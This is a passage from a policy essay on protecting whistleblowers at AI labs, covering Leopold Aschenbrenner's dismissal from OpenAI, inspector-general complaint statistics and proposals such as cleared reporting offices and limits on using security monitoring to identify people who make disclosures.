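OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, but there the employee wanted more security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later predicted a government AI project in *Situational Awareness*, wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and methods. He shared it with some of the company's directors. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

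OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner that April, citing a leak. He had shared a document on preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, and said he had removed anything sensitive. He claimed the company told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, stresses that this is only one side of the story and adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Sam Altman. OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and disagreed with his description of its security.

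The *Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The company said it had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner arrived. The incident suggests that the subject of his memo deserved serious consideration, though it doesn't prove that the memo was right.

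A closer relationship with the state might have helped him. The FBI and the NSA want to know when a lab's defenses are weak, and an employee with that complaint gives them useful information. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover the complaint, because the bill's definition of an "AI security vulnerability" includes a security lapse that could let a foreign entity steal advanced AI. The bill would protect a report to the FBI but might not protect a memo to outside directors, since it covers internal reports only to people "working for the employer".

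But Aschenbrenner's interests matched those of the intelligence agencies. A researcher who thought a lab was giving those agencies a dangerous model, or helping them spy on Americans, would benefit much less from the same relationship, because the officials receiving the complaint might work for the agency it was about.

### How the channels for cleared staff have performed

The official channels for people with clearances work, but slowly. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the inspectors general of six intelligence organizations had received 5,794 complaints over two years and opened 960 investigations. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of these, taking an average of 113 to 410 days depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days. These complaints covered all sorts of misconduct, so the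 figures don't show how often whistleblowers were right.

A lab might train, deploy and replace a model before an inspector general finishes an investigation. The inspector general could still punish retaliation or fix a bad policy, but an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to deploy next week needs an answer sooner.

In 2018 the *Daily Beast* described an unpublished review by the intelligence community's inspector general. The review covered 190 cases in which people said agencies had punished them for whistleblowing. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case, and that ruling took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were surely weak, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

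GAO found a somewhat similar pattern in 2015 when it examined retaliation complaints by FBI employees. Of 62 closed complaints, the Justice Department had ended 55 without relief and ordered a remedy in three. It rejected at least 17 partly because the employee had first reported the problem to the wrong person, sometimes a direct supervisor. Congress widened the list of permitted recipients in 2016, but the case is still a warning for labs because researchers usually take a problem to their supervisor first.

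These figures are old, and most of the people they cover worked for the government. Nobody has published comparable results for cleared employees of AI labs, of whom there are probably still few. Agencies may have improved since Congress strengthened the law, but a person deciding whether to report a danger has little recent evidence of it.

Politics can also block a report that an inspector general takes seriously. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence followed Justice Department advice and didn't send it to Congress within the seven days the law appeared to require. Congress received it weeks later, after the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

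### Possible remedies

A lab employee who learns of a classified warning may have nobody suitable to tell. Congress could designate a cleared office outside both the lab and the agency helping it to receive reports, and protect anyone at a lab who uses it. The intelligence community's inspector general already has the clearances and the investigators. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so an employee might reasonably doubt that the office is independent. The congressional intelligence committees are harder for a president to control, though they have few people who can judge whether a model is dangerous. Letting employees report to either one would be better than relying on one alone.

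Designating a cleared recipient for whistleblower reports adds a security risk, because each new office that receives secrets is another target for spies. It also would not help the far larger number of employees who know only company secrets. They would benefit more if Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and added something like the European rule on obtaining evidence. As drafted, the bill protects only a "lawful act", so a lab could argue that an employee who copied a file against its rules lost all protection.

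Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Labs could ban the use of monitoring data to identify people who make protected disclosures. President Obama set a federal precedent in his 2011 order on insider-threat programs, which barred those programs from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The FBI's warnings and the NSA's advice to labs could come with the same condition.

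A ban like this is easy to evade unless someone can check compliance. The monitoring system should record every search that security staff make, including whose activity they looked at and why. An outside auditor could then look for searches that began soon after an anonymous complaint. The companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors could ask them to do this too.

The ban doesn't have to protect spies who file complaints, though counterintelligence officers will object that it would. If a researcher with an open complaint sends training code to a foreign company, the lab should investigate the transfer as it would anyone else's. The ban would only stop the lab from searching everyone's messages to find out who had written to the attorney general. If investigating a transfer might also reveal who had complained, the board's lawyer could decide what to allow, and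 would sometimes get it wrong.

Labs could also reduce the need for secret copying. An employee could ask the board's safety committee to preserve certain documents, without taking them home or telling a manager. The committee would lock the originals against deletion so that an investigator could read them later. This should also appeal to the security team, because less material would be on personal laptops, where it could be stolen. It wouldn't persuade an employee who distrusts the board, and Aschenbrenner's experience, if he described it accurately, suggests that writing to directors can get an employee into trouble.
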